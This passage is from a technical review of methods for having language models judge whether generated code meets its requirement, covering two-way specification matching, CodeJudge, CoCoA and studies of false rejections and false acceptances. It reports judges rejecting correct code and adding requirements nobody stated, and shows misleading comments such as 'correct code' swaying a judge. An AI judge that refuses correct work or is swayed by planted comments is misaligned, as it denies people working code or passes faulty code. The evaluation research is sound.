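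| D, changed boundary | no, "above 100" is absent | no, "100 or more" is unrequested |
| E, correct, written differently | yes | yes |

A forward check alone would pass program C, however carefully the model carried it out. Program D fails in both directions because a changed function counts as both a missing function and an extra one. D fails only if the comparison treats "above 100" and "100 or more" as different functions. If it treats both as "filters orders by size", D passes in both directions.

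### Deciding what a requirement implies

The requirement limits the list used in the forward direction, but the reverse direction has no such list because requirements rarely specify the details they leave to the programmer. In the `/home` example, the script prints the number of files along with the group's name, although only the group is required. Most people would find the number harmless or even helpful, but a program that expects only the name in the script's output might fail.

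The reverse direction also checks more items, so false alarms are more likely. If each item has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, a correct program with 5 required functions and 40 described ones would fail the forward direction about 10% of the time and the reverse direction about 55% of the time.

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) gives a rule for this decision. It labels a change as an extra edit if the change falls outside the functions that the programmer had to change and those functions don't need it. Imports, helper functions and type definitions that those functions use are therefore exempt. The rule is fairly precise, but it requires a human programmer's version of the same change for comparison. It also covers only edits outside those functions, so it would not flag program C, where the logging line is inside the function that counts the orders.

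A broader prompt in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) has a model check a code change piece by piece and flag whatever it can't justify by the task or "a reasonable inference from it". The model first reads the rest of the project to work out what the task implies. For example, if the project logs every access to customer data, program C may be following that convention. A comparison step that uses only the requirement and the recovered specification would miss this.

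Vo and colleagues give no comparable rule. They write that the method checks whether the description satisfies the required functions "and vice-versa". The published algorithm makes a single call, `Compare(code_func_desc, required_func)`, which returns one truth value. The prompt behind this call may well cover both directions, but the algorithm doesn't specify how to treat a described function that has no counterpart. In the `/home` example, the reason given for the verdict is that the description matches the required functions and achieves the goal. That reason doesn't mention the message for an empty directory or the printed number of files, so a reader can't tell whether the model treated them as implied or missed them.

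For the pseudocode method, the published algorithm checks only whether the pseudocode covers the required functions. This is a forward check, so extra behaviour would pass unless the model flagged it unprompted. That is a serious gap when an unrequested action could be a security risk.

### The test on 150 Bash tasks

Vo and colleagues tested both methods on three suites of 50 tasks each. The first contains general single-line commands, the second contains single-line commands for monitoring and administering systems, and the third contains harder tasks about the Bash language. Granite-34B-Code-Instruct, an IBM model from 2024, wrote the scripts. The description of the set-up doesn't name the model that judged them. The researchers then ran each script and used the result as the ground truth for whether it was correct.

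The baseline was *ICE-Score* (Zhuo, 2023), a form of direct judging that shows a model the problem and the code and asks for a rating from 0 to 4. The instructions tell the model to identify the required functions and check that the code covers them all, so the explicit check runs only forward, from the requirements to the code.

The new methods agreed with the execution results more often than ICE-Score did, by up to 8 percentage points. Two-way matching usually did slightly better than the pseudocode method, and combining them often helped a little more. In a suite of 50 tasks, 8 points amount to four scripts. Even if a new method and ICE-Score had disagreed on only those four, and the new method had been right every time, chance alone would produce a result this one-sided one time in eight. The advantage typically appeared in all three suites, so it is less likely to be due to chance,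 but its size remains uncertain.

Vo and colleagues report accuracy, precision, recall and F1, but they don't break the errors down into missing and extra functions. The gain could come from the reverse direction, from listing the required functions first, or from judging a description instead of the code. Testing a version with only the forward direction would have helped separate these explanations.

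The execution results are also an awkward standard for judging extra behaviour. Vo and colleagues explained in 2024 that their platform fails a script that makes any unexpected change to the file system. A script with unnecessary steps still passes if those steps leave no trace. For example, one command that passed created an empty file and then filled it with a second instruction that would have created the file anyway.

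The platform's designers thought it had failed some commands that should have passed. One of these commands was meant to put a line number in front of every line of a file, and it did, but it saved the result in a new file. A reverse check that flagged the new file as extra behaviour would also have failed the command, even though the designers thought it was acceptable.

Another command computed the date 90 days from today and stored it in a variable without printing it. The designers again thought it should pass. But the task was to write a command "which will give me the date", and a user who ran this one would see nothing, so a forward check could reasonably report a missing feature.

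### Using the verdicts to repair scripts

In a second experiment, Vo and colleagues sent the verdicts and reasons back to the model that had written the script so it could try again. They compared this with a single attempt and with self-reflection, in which the model criticises its own script without the two methods. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large, all from 2024. The table gives the percentage of scripts that passed when run.

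| Model | Setting | Suite 1 | Suite 2 | Suite 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | single attempt | 86 | 72 | 68 |
| | self-reflection | 84 | 76 | 72 |
| | feedback from the two methods | 88 | 82 | 74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | single attempt | 68 | 52 | 46 |
| | self-reflection | 74 | 64 | 52 |
| | feedback from the two methods | 72 | 76 | 50 |
| Mistral Large | single attempt | 76 | 66 | 54 |
| | self-reflection | 76 | 70 | 58 |
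| | feedback from the two methods | 80 | 76 | 58 |

Feedback from the two methods beat a single attempt in all nine cases, but the gains varied widely. Llama's share of working scripts rose from 52% to 76% on the second suite (twelve more scripts), while GPT-4o's rose from 86% to 88% on the first suite (one more).

Self-reflection is a fairer comparison than a single attempt because it also gives the model another chance. The feedback did better than self-reflection in six of the nine cases, equally well in one, and worse in two, both with Llama. On average, self-reflection gained 4.2 points over a single attempt and the feedback gained 7.6, so self-reflection achieved more than half of the improvement without matching any functions.

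A wrong verdict can also lead the model to break a working script. In the *ScriptSmith* experiments, one task was to find files accessed within the last hour, and the first script did so correctly. CodeSift rejected it, and the model then replaced the access-time option with the modification-time option.

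## Judging code directly against the requirement: false rejections and false acceptances

Checking code through a recovered specification takes more work than judging it directly, and the specification can omit a fault that is in the code. The method is therefore worth using only if it makes fewer mistakes than direct judging. Jin and Chen measured the mistakes of direct judges in two studies, published in August 2025 and March 2026.

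### The effect of asking for an explanation and a fix

The 2025 study used only correct programs. In 2026, Jin and Chen added a faulty program for every requirement, so they could count false acceptances as well as false rejections. The 737 pairs are short Python functions from the public collections HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs.

Five models judged every program with three prompts. The shortest prompt requires only a yes or no, and the second also requires a brief explanation. The longest requires a yes or no first and then, if the answer is no, an explanation and a corrected program. The table compares the shortest and longest prompts on HumanEval for GPT-4o (2024) and two models from 2025.

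| Model | False rejection, verdict only | False rejection, with explanation and fix | False acceptance, verdict only | False acceptance, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |

With the short prompt, all three models rejected about a quarter of the correct programs. The long prompt made all three stricter, and GPT-4o changed by far the most. Its false rejections rose from 43 to 120 of the 164 correct programs, while its false acceptances fell from 4 to none. Its macro recall, the average of its success rates on correct and faulty code, fell from 86% to 63%.

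The trade-off looks even worse when most code is correct. If 80 of 100 programs are correct, GPT-4o would reject about 21 correct programs with the short prompt and about 59 with the long one. It would catch 19 or 20 of the 20 faulty programs with the short prompt and all 20 with the long one.

The two smaller open models were less predictable. Llama 3.1 8B rejected 57.3% of the correct HumanEval programs even with the short prompt. For Mistral Small 3.1, asking for an explanation without a fix lowered false rejections from 35.9% to 31.1% but raised false acceptances from 6.7% to 14.6%.

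Jin and Chen conclude that asking a model to explain and repair code makes it more likely to assume that something is wrong. The order of the long prompt supports this, because the model gives its verdict before it writes the explanation, so the written explanation can't have informed the verdict. The model also has more to do after a "no" than after a "yes", which may make "no" look like the expected answer.

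The exact rates also depend on the set-up. When asked for only a verdict, GPT-4o falsely rejected 47.6% of the HumanEval programs in the 2025 study and 26.2% in the 2026 study.

### The reasons for rejecting correct programs

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations of false rejections by the main reason the model gave. Four reasons account for 87.2% of them. The last column of the table gives a hypothetical example of each reason, in which a judge wrongly rejects program A, which correctly counts the live orders above 100 euros.

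| Stated reason | Share | The model's claim | Invented example for program A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic error | 48.2% | The algorithm is wrong or lacks a step, often with no example that anyone could test | "The loop does not count the orders properly." |
| Added requirement | 14.1% | The code breaks a condition that the requirement does not contain | "It must report an error if there are no orders." |
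| Boundary error | 13.2% | The code is wrong at a limit where it is in fact right | "An order of exactly 100 should count." |
| Misread specification | 11.7% | The code fails at something the requirement does not mean | "It should add up the totals." |

Complaints about speed, style or rounding were rare. The judges mostly claimed that the code would do the wrong thing.

Recovering a specification might prevent some of these mistakes. A model that only describes program A may be less likely to look for a broken loop than one that judges it. Added requirements and misread specifications are harder to prevent, because the model still has to interpret the requirement in the comparison step.

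### Wrong labels and newer models

Some of these rejections were correct. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) repeated the experiment with the same programs and prompts, and also checked whether the programs labeled correct really were. One MBPP task is to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For the input 7, the program labeled correct returns 6, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7. A judge that rejected this program was right, but its rejection counted as false under the original labels.

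The collection's 533 MBPP pairs also cover only 91 different requirements, so one wrong label can count against the same model several times.

Farrag used six models available in November 2026: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and the Flash versions of DeepSeek V4.1, GLM 5.3, MiMo V2.6 and Qwen 3.8. Under the original labels, these models already did much better than the five older ones. Farrag then checked the programs against stronger tests, added Java translations, and finally searched for inputs on which the programs still labelled correct would fail, which exposed 79 more faulty programs.

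| Models and labels | False rejection, verdict only | False rejection, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Six newer models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Six newer models, labels checked with stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Six newer models, labels after the further search | 3.7% | 5.9% |

On the final labels, the newer models accepted 1.0% of faulty programs when asked for only a verdict and 0.8% when also asked for an explanation and a fix. Their actual false rejection rates may be slightly higher than the last row shows. Farrag looked for faulty programs mainly among those that some model had rejected, so faulty programs that every model accepted may still be labeled correct.

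The longer prompt still raises false rejections by a similar proportion in the newer models. With the original labels, they rejected 1.37 times as many correct programs under the long prompt as under the short one, compared with 1.45 times in the original study. The absolute increase is smaller because the newer models start from a lower rate. The effect may shrink further in stronger models. On the labels checked with stronger tests, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of correct programs with the long prompt, while the smaller Claude Haiku rejected 18.6%.

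On short, self-contained functions, these figures leave specification recovery little room to improve on direct judgment. To match a false acceptance rate of 1%, a check with a recovery step and a comparison step would have to catch 99% of faults, so each step would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time. The check would also have to keep false rejections below 4%.

Even a good judge can raise many false alarms when faults are rare. If 10 of 100 programs are faulty, Farrag's rates for the long prompt imply 9.9 correct rejections and 5.3 false ones, so about a third of the rejected programs would be correct.

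### Missing logic and excess logic

Jin and Chen label each faulty program with one of six fault types. Two of them, "missing logic" and "excess logic", are close to missing features and extra behaviour. The study doesn't report how often the judges accepted each type, so it doesn't show which of the two they overlook more often. For the faulty programs that the judges rejected, GPT-4o compared each judge's explanation with the labelled fault type. For missing logic, 81% of the explanations matched the label, but for excess logic, 55% described some other type of fault.

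This could mean that models understand omissions better than additions, but it could also reflect a tendency to label every fault an omission. In one example, a loop that counts the digits of a number stops when the number reaches 12 instead of 0. The explanation identified the faulty condition and described its effect correctly, but it counted as a mismatch because it described the fault as missing logic, and the fault was labeled as a wrong value. A model that described every fault as missing logic would match all the omissions and none of the additions.

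Farrag instead asked whether the explanation pointed to the change that makes the program faulty. Other models judged that it did in 99.5% of 3,643 correct rejections. The newer models nearly always found the fault in these short programs, regardless of how they would have classified it.

Neither study covers extra behaviour like that of program C, which returns the right number of orders but also writes customers' names to a log. The faults in these collections cause a wrong output, an error or an endless loop, and "excess logic" in them means an unneeded step that spoils the result. A judge asked whether program C meets the requirement could reasonably answer yes, since it counts the right orders. Low false acceptance rates on these collections therefore don't show that a direct judge would catch unrequested actions.

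### Analysing the code before giving a verdict

Earlier direct judges include Zhuo's ICE-Score, in which a model rates code from 0 to 4. *CODEJUDGE* (Tong and Zhang, 2024) splits the judgement into two calls. In the first, a model lists the required functions, examines the code and reports any requirement that the code doesn't fulfil. In the second, it turns this report into a yes or no. Patel and colleagues later compared their own method with both.

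CodeJudge resembles specification recovery because a model writes a text about the code before the verdict is reached. But this text already assesses the code, and the model sees the requirement when writing it. Tong and Zhang tested the methods with a late-2023 version of GPT-3.5. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts without a reference implementation.

| Method | HumanEval-X, introductory tasks | APPS, competition tasks | BigCodeBench, tasks with many library calls |
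|---|---|---|---|
| Plain yes or no | 65.2 | 40.3 | 41.7 |
| ICE-Score, only a rating of 4 counts as correct | 62.5 | 52.0 | 46.5 |
| CodeJudge | 73.1 | 57.0 | 54.6 |

CodeJudge was the most accurate on all three collections, but all three methods did poorly on the harder tasks, where the plain judge was right less than half the time. Giving CodeJudge a reference implementation raised its accuracy on BigCodeBench to 74.6%, but someone checking new code usually doesn't have one.

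A rating can penalise a correct program merely for being written differently. In one example, the task is to put the letters of each word in alphabetical order. Without a reference implementation, ICE-Score gave 2 points both to a program that omits the last step and to one that does nothing. It gave 3 to a correct program that builds the words one by one, which would therefore fail under a rule that passes only a 4. CodeJudge judged all of these programs correctly. But *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found that superficial features of code still bias judges when the prompt has them write test cases first.

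CodeJudge has little protection against extra behaviour. Its first call checks only for requirements that the code doesn't fulfil, which is the forward direction of the two-way matching that Vo and colleagues proposed. A second version rates faults by severity, counting logic errors as major and "inefficient or unnecessary statements" as negligible. The line in program C that logs customers' names fits best under unnecessary statements, so it would probably be rated negligible.

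Tong and Zhang also examined 600 wrong verdicts. In 53% of them the model misunderstood the code, in 26% it misidentified the requirements, and in 21% it required error handling that the task didn't need. This unneeded error handling closely resembles the added requirements that Jin and Chen found.

Jin and Chen (2025) tried two prompts that also put the analysis before the verdict and don't ask for a fix. The *two-phase prompt* has the model list what the requirement obliges the code to do, mark each obligation as satisfied or not, and then decide. The *behaviour-comparison prompt* is their version of specification recovery within a single reply, and the model sees the requirement throughout. The table gives the percentage of correct programs falsely rejected with each prompt.

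| Model | Collection | Verdict only | Two-phase | Behaviour comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | HumanEval | 47.6 | 28.0 | 14.6 |
| | MBPP | 36.3 | 51.7 | 31.1 |
| | QuixBugs | 37.5 | 30.0 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | HumanEval | 40.9 | 32.3 | 26.2 |
| | MBPP | 33.5 | 30.9 | 37.5 |
| | QuixBugs | 27.5 | 17.5 | 15.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | HumanEval | 22.0 | 17.1 | 22.0 |
| | MBPP | 43.1 | 33.9 | 37.3 |
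| | QuixBugs | 20.0 | 22.5 | 17.5 |

Behaviour comparison lowered false rejections in seven of the nine cases, and by 11 points on average over all nine. About two thirds of that reduction came from GPT-4o. The two-phase prompt lowered them by 5 points on average. It has the model analyse only the requirement in advance, so the difference is some evidence that describing the code also helps.

The experiment contained no faulty programs, which is a serious gap because a prompt that accepted everything would have had a false rejection rate of zero. A model that describes faulty code too vaguely, as in "counts large orders", will also find fewer differences and accept more programs, good and bad. These results therefore don't show whether a judge with fewer false rejections is more accurate or only more lenient.

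### Running the proposed fix

If a judge rejects a program and proposes a correction, a computer can run both versions. Jin and Chen built a filter on this idea. It runs the original and the corrected program on the collection's own tests and on further inputs that GPT-4o generates:

- If both programs pass and give the same outputs, the fix changed nothing that matters, and the verdict becomes yes.
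- If the original passes and the fix fails, the fix did damage, and the verdict becomes yes.
- If the original fails and the fix passes, the verdict stays no.
- If both fail, the filter falls back on the collection's own tests and may ask the judge again, up to twice. If that settles nothing, the verdict stays no.

The filter cut the average false rejection rate across the five models from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. False acceptance rates rose slightly in most cases. For example, GPT-4o's rose from zero to 1.8% on HumanEval.

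Farrag found that the filter depends less on tests than it appears to. This matters because someone with a good set of tests could run the code and skip the judge. The original experiment never executed its MBPP tests, so any function that loaded without an error passed them. When Farrag repeated the experiment with working tests, the filter reversed 62 of 195 false rejections of Python programs. False rejections fell from 12.5% to 8.6%, and false acceptances rose from 0.8% to 1.2%. The rates were the same when the filter could use little more than the examples printed in the requirement.

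Comparing the two programs also uncovered real faults in the collection. In 82 of the 195 cases, the fix and the supposedly correct original program gave different outputs on some generated input. The requirement allowed that input in 64 of these cases. Of those 64, it supported the fix's output in 57 and the original program's in only 2.

The filter could increase false acceptances of programs with extra behaviour. Suppose a judge correctly rejects program C and proposes a fix that removes the line that writes to the log. Both versions return the same number for every list of orders, so a filter that compares only returned values would classify the fix as unnecessary and accept program C.

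A judge that can run code can still reject correct programs. Farrag also gave the HumanEval programs to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-6.2 Astra, and allowed it to use Python. Codex accepted none of the 157 faulty programs but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones. In 168 of the 171 reviews in which it used commands, it ran only its own fixed version of the program, which can't show that the original was wrong.

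### Judges that accept too much

Other experiments found mostly false acceptances. In *Semantic vs. Structural Signals*, Fedrushkov, He and colleagues (2026) had models score solutions to HumanEval-X, a version of HumanEval in several programming languages. The judges, particularly the larger ones, did well on programs that models had written. But they failed to separate correct solutions from copies with a minimal mutation. The log-probability that a model assigns to code given the task consistently separated correct solutions from mutated copies, but it did worse on model-written programs.

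This seems to conflict with the results for GPT-4o, which accepted only 2.4% of the faulty HumanEval programs when Jin and Chen asked for just a yes-or-no verdict. The form of the answer may explain part of the difference. A program with one wrong sign is almost entirely right, so it can reasonably get a high quality score even though it fails the requirement.

*Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* gives the clearest evidence of leniency. It tested 14 models on whether C programs satisfied properties such as always terminating and never using memory outside the permitted area. The models wrongly passed about seven programs for every one they wrongly failed. Half of the 500 tasks contained a violation. Taken together, the models missed roughly 31% of the violations and wrongly failed about 4% of the programs without one.

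The models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.7, from 2026, missed 8% of the violations, while Mistral Large 3 missed half. Detection also fell in longer programs. Qwen3-32B detected 90% of violations in programs of up to 25 lines but only 32% in programs of 101 to 200 lines. Even Opus 4.7 detected only 78% at that length. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* attributes 44% of the wrong passes to overlooking the input or path that triggers the fault.

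In another 27%, the model noticed the fault and dismissed it. For example, one program clears 41 bytes of a 40-byte record. Devstral 2 worked out both numbers but called the program acceptable on the grounds that the extra byte would not cause a crash. The property forbids any access outside the record, whether or not it causes a crash. Devstral 2 therefore dropped a condition from the requirement, unlike Jin and Chen's judges, which often added one.

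### What decides the direction

The instructions probably account for part of the contrast. The prompts for the C programs define the property precisely and tell the model to pass any program that satisfies it, even one with other problems. That discourages the model from adding requirements and favours acceptance. Jin and Chen's longest prompt asks for a repair, which favours rejection.

The questions also differ. A property such as "never exceeds the allowed range" can fail on a single rare input, and a judge that misses that input will accept the program. A requirement in ordinary language leaves many details open, so a judge can find something to object to even in a correct program.

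Whether a model reasons before or after its verdict also affects false rejections. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on 114 pairs of correct and faulty modules in Verilog, a language for designing computer hardware. The models made more than five false rejections for every fault they missed. Having the weaker models reason before the verdict sharply reduced their false rejections, and where the reasoning came mattered more than whether the prompt asked for it. This would explain why Jin and Chen's long prompt, which asked for an explanation after the verdict, increased false rejections, while their behaviour-comparison prompt mostly reduced them.

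Individual models also tend toward different errors. In the 2026 study, Jin and Chen looked for verdicts that contradicted the model's own explanation. In 93% of GPT-4o's contradictions, the model rejected code that its explanation supported. In 88% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's contradictions, the model accepted the code while describing a fault in it.

The most important factor for someone checking generated code may be whether a human or a model wrote it. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), judges underestimated the correctness of human-written code and overestimated that of model-written code. A possible reason is that human code looks less natural to a model than code from another model. The correct HumanEval solutions are human-written, so a judge may well make fewer false rejections and more false acceptances on generated code than these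 experiments found. The faulty programs may also make the judges look more accurate than they are, since Mahmud found that models miss far fewer deliberately inserted faults than real ones. Choosing among many generated programs adds to the danger, because Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found that selecting code by a judge's score can raise the score without raising correctness.

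## CoCoA: judging a written explanation instead of the code

CoCoA, short for "code comprehension then auditing", does not show the code to the model that judges it. One model, the explainer, reads the requirement and the code and writes an explanation. A second model, the judge, reads the requirement and the explanation and decides whether the code is correct. The explanation is a recovered specification, so the explainer does the recovery step and the judge does the comparison step. The same model can fill both roles in separate calls.

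CoCoA grew out of *AIME* (Patel, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), which found that a single GPT-4o judge missed too many errors. *AIME* divided the job among six judges, which separately assessed syntax, logic, correctness, readability, speed and redundancy, and this raised the error detection rate by up to 62%. In the 2026 version of the paper, Patel and colleagues replace that method with CoCoA and address the opposite problem, judges that reject too much correct code.

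### Five levels of detail

The explainer works at one of five levels, each with its own prompt.

| Level | What the explainer should write | Cases the code may not handle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The goal the code is trying to achieve, without implementation details | Ignore them |
| 2 | The main algorithm and its key assumptions, with worked examples | Do not speculate about them |
| 3 | An explanation with worked examples | No instruction |
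| 4 | A detailed explanation with worked examples | Discuss those that may be missing |
| 5 | An exhaustive explanation with exhaustive worked examples | List all of them, with every failure mode and logical weakness |

All five prompts ask for a neutral report and forbid criticism, which seems inconsistent with the last column of levels 4 and 5. From level 2 upwards, the explainer must describe exactly what the code does, even where that contradicts the requirement. Level 1 asks only what the code is meant to do, which is a weaker demand because a program with one wrong comparison sign is still meant to do the right thing.

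The judge is prompted to assume that the explanation is faithful, so it has no protection against the explainer's mistakes. It must check that the explanation covers all the requirements and is consistent with them. Coverage is the forward direction of two-way matching, and a missing feature should fail this check. The prompt doesn't include a check for behaviour that the requirement doesn't mention. Program C counts the right orders but also logs customers' names. An explanation of it would cover the requirement without contradicting it, so the judge would probably accept the program.

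### The sum and the product of a list

One HumanEval task is to return the sum and the product of a list of integers, or 0 and 1 if the list is empty. The correct program sets the sum to 0 and the product to 1, then loops through the list, adding each number to the sum and multiplying the product by it. If the list is empty, the loop body never runs, so the program returns 0 and 1.

Patel and colleagues added false comments to this program, including one that gives the product's starting value as 0. The direct judge CodeJudge reported that the product starts at 0 and that the program handles the empty list incorrectly, although the code sets the product to 1. Another direct judge, which had to describe and assess the code in a single reply, made the same mistake about the empty list. It also counted a false comment as a fault in the program.

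CoCoA accepted the program at level 2. The explainer wrote that an empty list gives a sum of 0 and a product of 1, and the judge correctly found that this agreed with the requirement. But the explainer had read the requirement, which contains the same statement, so a careless explainer could have written that sentence even if the code had started the product at 0.

At level 5, the explainer has to look for weaknesses. Its explanation of the program (without the false comments) lists seven supposed missing cases and vulnerabilities, although the program is correct. One is that a large product could exceed Python's maximum integer size, but Python has no such maximum. Another is that the program doesn't check for items that aren't integers, although the task specifies a list of integers. Such a list could lead a judge to reject a correct program.

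### The experiment

Patel and colleagues used nine datasets with a total of 1,380 tasks. Five of the datasets are the Python, C++, Go, JavaScript and Java versions of HumanEval. The others are competition tasks from APPS, tasks from BigCodeBench that involve many library calls, the hard tasks from the debugging collection DebugBench, and VibePass. Every task comes with a correct and a faulty program, each with and without misleading comments, which makes about 5,500 programs.

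The explainers and judges were GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, small models from 2024 that are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. For most of the datasets, a model made the faulty programs by altering correct ones. The model was prompted to add subtle bugs, with suggested changes such as `<=` to `<` or `==` to `!=`.

The faults in *VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) occurred naturally in programs that models wrote for hard programming problems and that passed between 10% and 90% of the official tests. The main fault is a missing edge case in 32% of these programs, a wrong condition in 28% and an off-by-one error in 27%.

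### The score for accepting everything

The headline result is that CoCoA has a much higher F1 than direct judging, with similar or better accuracy. With correct code as the positive class, a check can raise its F1 simply by accepting more programs. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that a classifier with no information about its examples gets the highest expected F1 by labelling all of them positive. If a share b of the programs is correct and a check accepts a share c of them at random, their formula becomes

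expected F1 = 2bc / (b + c)

In CoCoA's experiment half the programs are correct, so b = 0.5. A check that accepts a random quarter of the programs then has an F1 of 33.3, one that accepts a random half has 50, and one that accepts everything has 66.7. All three have an accuracy of 50%, so F1 can double with no improvement in telling correct programs from incorrect ones.

On evenly split data, F1 and accuracy together determine the two error rates. Let t be the share of correct programs that the check accepts and u the share of faulty programs that it accepts. Then accuracy is A = (1 + t − u) / 2 and F1 is F = 2t / (1 + t + u), which gives

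t = F(1 − A) / (1 − F) and u = 1 + t − 2A

For GPT-4o-mini on Python HumanEval, F = 0.726 and A = 0.715, which give t ≈ 0.755 and u ≈ 0.325. The last two columns of the next table come from this calculation. For each dataset, the table shows the F1 and accuracy at the level of detail with the highest F1.

| Dataset, with GPT-4o-mini | F1 | Accuracy | Correct programs rejected | Faulty programs accepted |
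|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 72.6 | 71.5 | 24% | 33% |
| HumanEval, Java | 72.9 | 70.8 | 21% | 37% |
| BigCodeBench | 69.6 | 62.1 | 13% | 63% |
| DebugBench | 68.6 | 58.5 | 9% | 74% |
| APPS | 66.7 | 51.2 | 2% | 95% |
| VibePass | 65.5 | 49.3 | 4% | 98% |
| Accepting everything | 66.7 | 50.0 | 0% | 100% |

CoCoA can tell correct programs from faulty ones on the simple HumanEval functions. On APPS and VibePass, it accepts nearly every program and does no better than accepting all of them. Its F1 of 65.5 on VibePass treats correct code as the positive class, and would fall to about 4 if faulty code were the positive class.

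Patel and colleagues divide DebugBench into syntax errors, logic errors, reference errors and programs with several errors, and report that CoCoA improves on direct judging in all four groups. With GPT-4o-mini, its best F1 scores were 68.4, 68.5, 71.0 and 66.0, against about 40 for CodeJudge. Accepting every program would have scored 66.7 in each group, so CoCoA beat that baseline in three of the four. With Qwen2.5-7B, CoCoA's best scores ranged from 56.4 to 63.8, all below the baseline.

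One of the published figures for the direct judges is certainly wrong. The results for plain judging on Python HumanEval give an F1 of 6.0 and an accuracy of 66.5%. On evenly split data, a judge with that accuracy must accept at least 33% of the correct programs, so its F1 must be at least 49.6. The 6.0 is probably a misprint, and it makes CoCoA's advantage on that dataset look far larger than it could have been.

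### Human and model authors in VibePass

Accuracy on VibePass was sometimes below 50%, which is odd because guessing should give 50%. With Qwen2.5-7B as explainer and judge, it was between 42.3% and 48.1% at all five levels of detail. GPT-4o-mini fell to 44.3% at level 5, where it accepted about 29% of the correct programs and 40% of the faulty ones.

The choice of programs may be the reason. In VibePass, people wrote all the correct programs and models wrote all the faulty ones. If judges underrate human code and overrate model code, as earlier experiments with direct judges found, that preference pushes them toward the wrong answer on every pair. An explanation hides much of the code's style from the judge, but the explainer still sees it.

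Stronger models find many of these faults. Bansal and colleagues had 12 models from 2025 and early 2026 judge the VibePass programs directly. On average the models recognised the fault in 71.4% of cases, and the best, GPT-5.2 Codex, did so in 85.0%. These figures seem to cover only faulty programs, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. A test that exposes the fault is better evidence that a model has understood it. On average the models gave both the right verdict and such a test in 49.9% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 75.1%.

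CoCoA with GPT-4o-mini rejected about 2% of the faulty VibePass programs at level 1. Much of the gap must come from the difference between the models. Patel and colleagues did not run CoCoA with models of this strength, so their results don't show whether a better explainer would include the faults that GPT-4o-mini left out of its explanations.

### Short explanations lose faults and long ones invent them

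The results for GPT-4o-mini on Python HumanEval show how the two error rates change with the level of detail. These rates are again calculated from F1 and accuracy.

| Level of detail | F1 | Accuracy | Correct programs rejected | Faulty programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0 | 68.2 | 22% | 41% |
| 2 | 72.6 | 71.5 | 24% | 33% |
| 3 | 72.0 | 72.1 | 28% | 28% |
| 4 | 66.0 | 68.5 | 39% | 24% |
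| 5 | 43.5 | 61.0 | 70% | 8% |

False acceptances fall and false rejections rise at each successive level. Patel and colleagues found that vague explanations cause most false acceptances, and level 1 explanations are vague by design. Worked examples should help from level 2 on, but only if the explainer picks one that exposes the error. Program D wrongly counts orders of exactly 100 euros, so an example with orders of 80 and 120 euros would miss the error. In the sum-and-product task, the explainer simply used the examples from the requirement.

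Patel and colleagues attribute the extra false rejections to implementation detail, which they say makes the judge overcautious. But their prompts at levels 4 and 5 ask both for more detail and for cases that the code fails to handle. The biggest jump in false rejections comes at level 5, where the explainer must list every weakness it can think of. A judge told to trust the explanation will naturally give weight to such a list. An exhaustive description with no list of weaknesses might keep the small faults visible without causing so many false rejections, but none of the five prompts asks for such a description.

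The headline figures use the level that gave the highest F1 for each model and dataset, which the researchers chose after seeing the results. Someone checking new code has to pick a level in advance, and level 2 would be the natural choice because it most often had the highest F1. For GPT-4o-mini, using level 2 throughout changes nothing on Python, Java or BigCodeBench, but it lowers accuracy on DebugBench from 58.5% to 54.5%.

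Choosing by F1 also favours lenient explanations. On DebugBench, GPT-4o-mini was slightly more accurate at level 5 (59.1%) than at level 3 (58.5%), but its F1 was much lower (53.0 against 68.6). The check accepted about 46% of the correct programs and 28% of the faulty ones at level 5, compared with about 91% and 74% at level 3. Which level is better depends on whether accepting a faulty program does more harm than rejecting a correct one, but choosing by F1 selects level 3 either way.

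### Misleading comments

Comments don't affect what a program does, so a good check should ignore them, but they often change the verdicts of direct judges. When Moon and colleagues added comments that described the wrong task, GPT-4o rejected more programs, both correct and faulty. As a result, its accuracy on correct programs fell by 22 to 27 points in C++, Python, Java and JavaScript, while its accuracy on faulty programs rose by 15 to 19 points.

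When Patel and colleagues added such comments, CoCoA at level 2 lost less F1 than the direct judges, averaged over the nine datasets. In the sum-and-product example, the explainer left out the false comments, so they never reached the judge, which may explain the smaller loss. Part of this stability is less impressive, because CoCoA's F1 can hardly change on a dataset where it accepts nearly everything with or without the comments.

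Comments can also make a model more likely to accept faulty code. In the experiment by Moon and colleagues, adding the words "correct code" at the top lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on faulty programs by 9 to 12 points. Patel and colleagues tested only comments that describe the code wrongly, but in generated code the more common danger is probably a comment that restates the requirement next to a line that doesn't fulfil it. An explainer that copies this comment produces a false acceptance, and copying is easy at the lower levels of detail.

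### The explainer matters more than the judge

The two steps are separate calls, so Patel and colleagues could use a different model for each. The table shows the average accuracy on the Python, C++ and Go versions of HumanEval at level 2.

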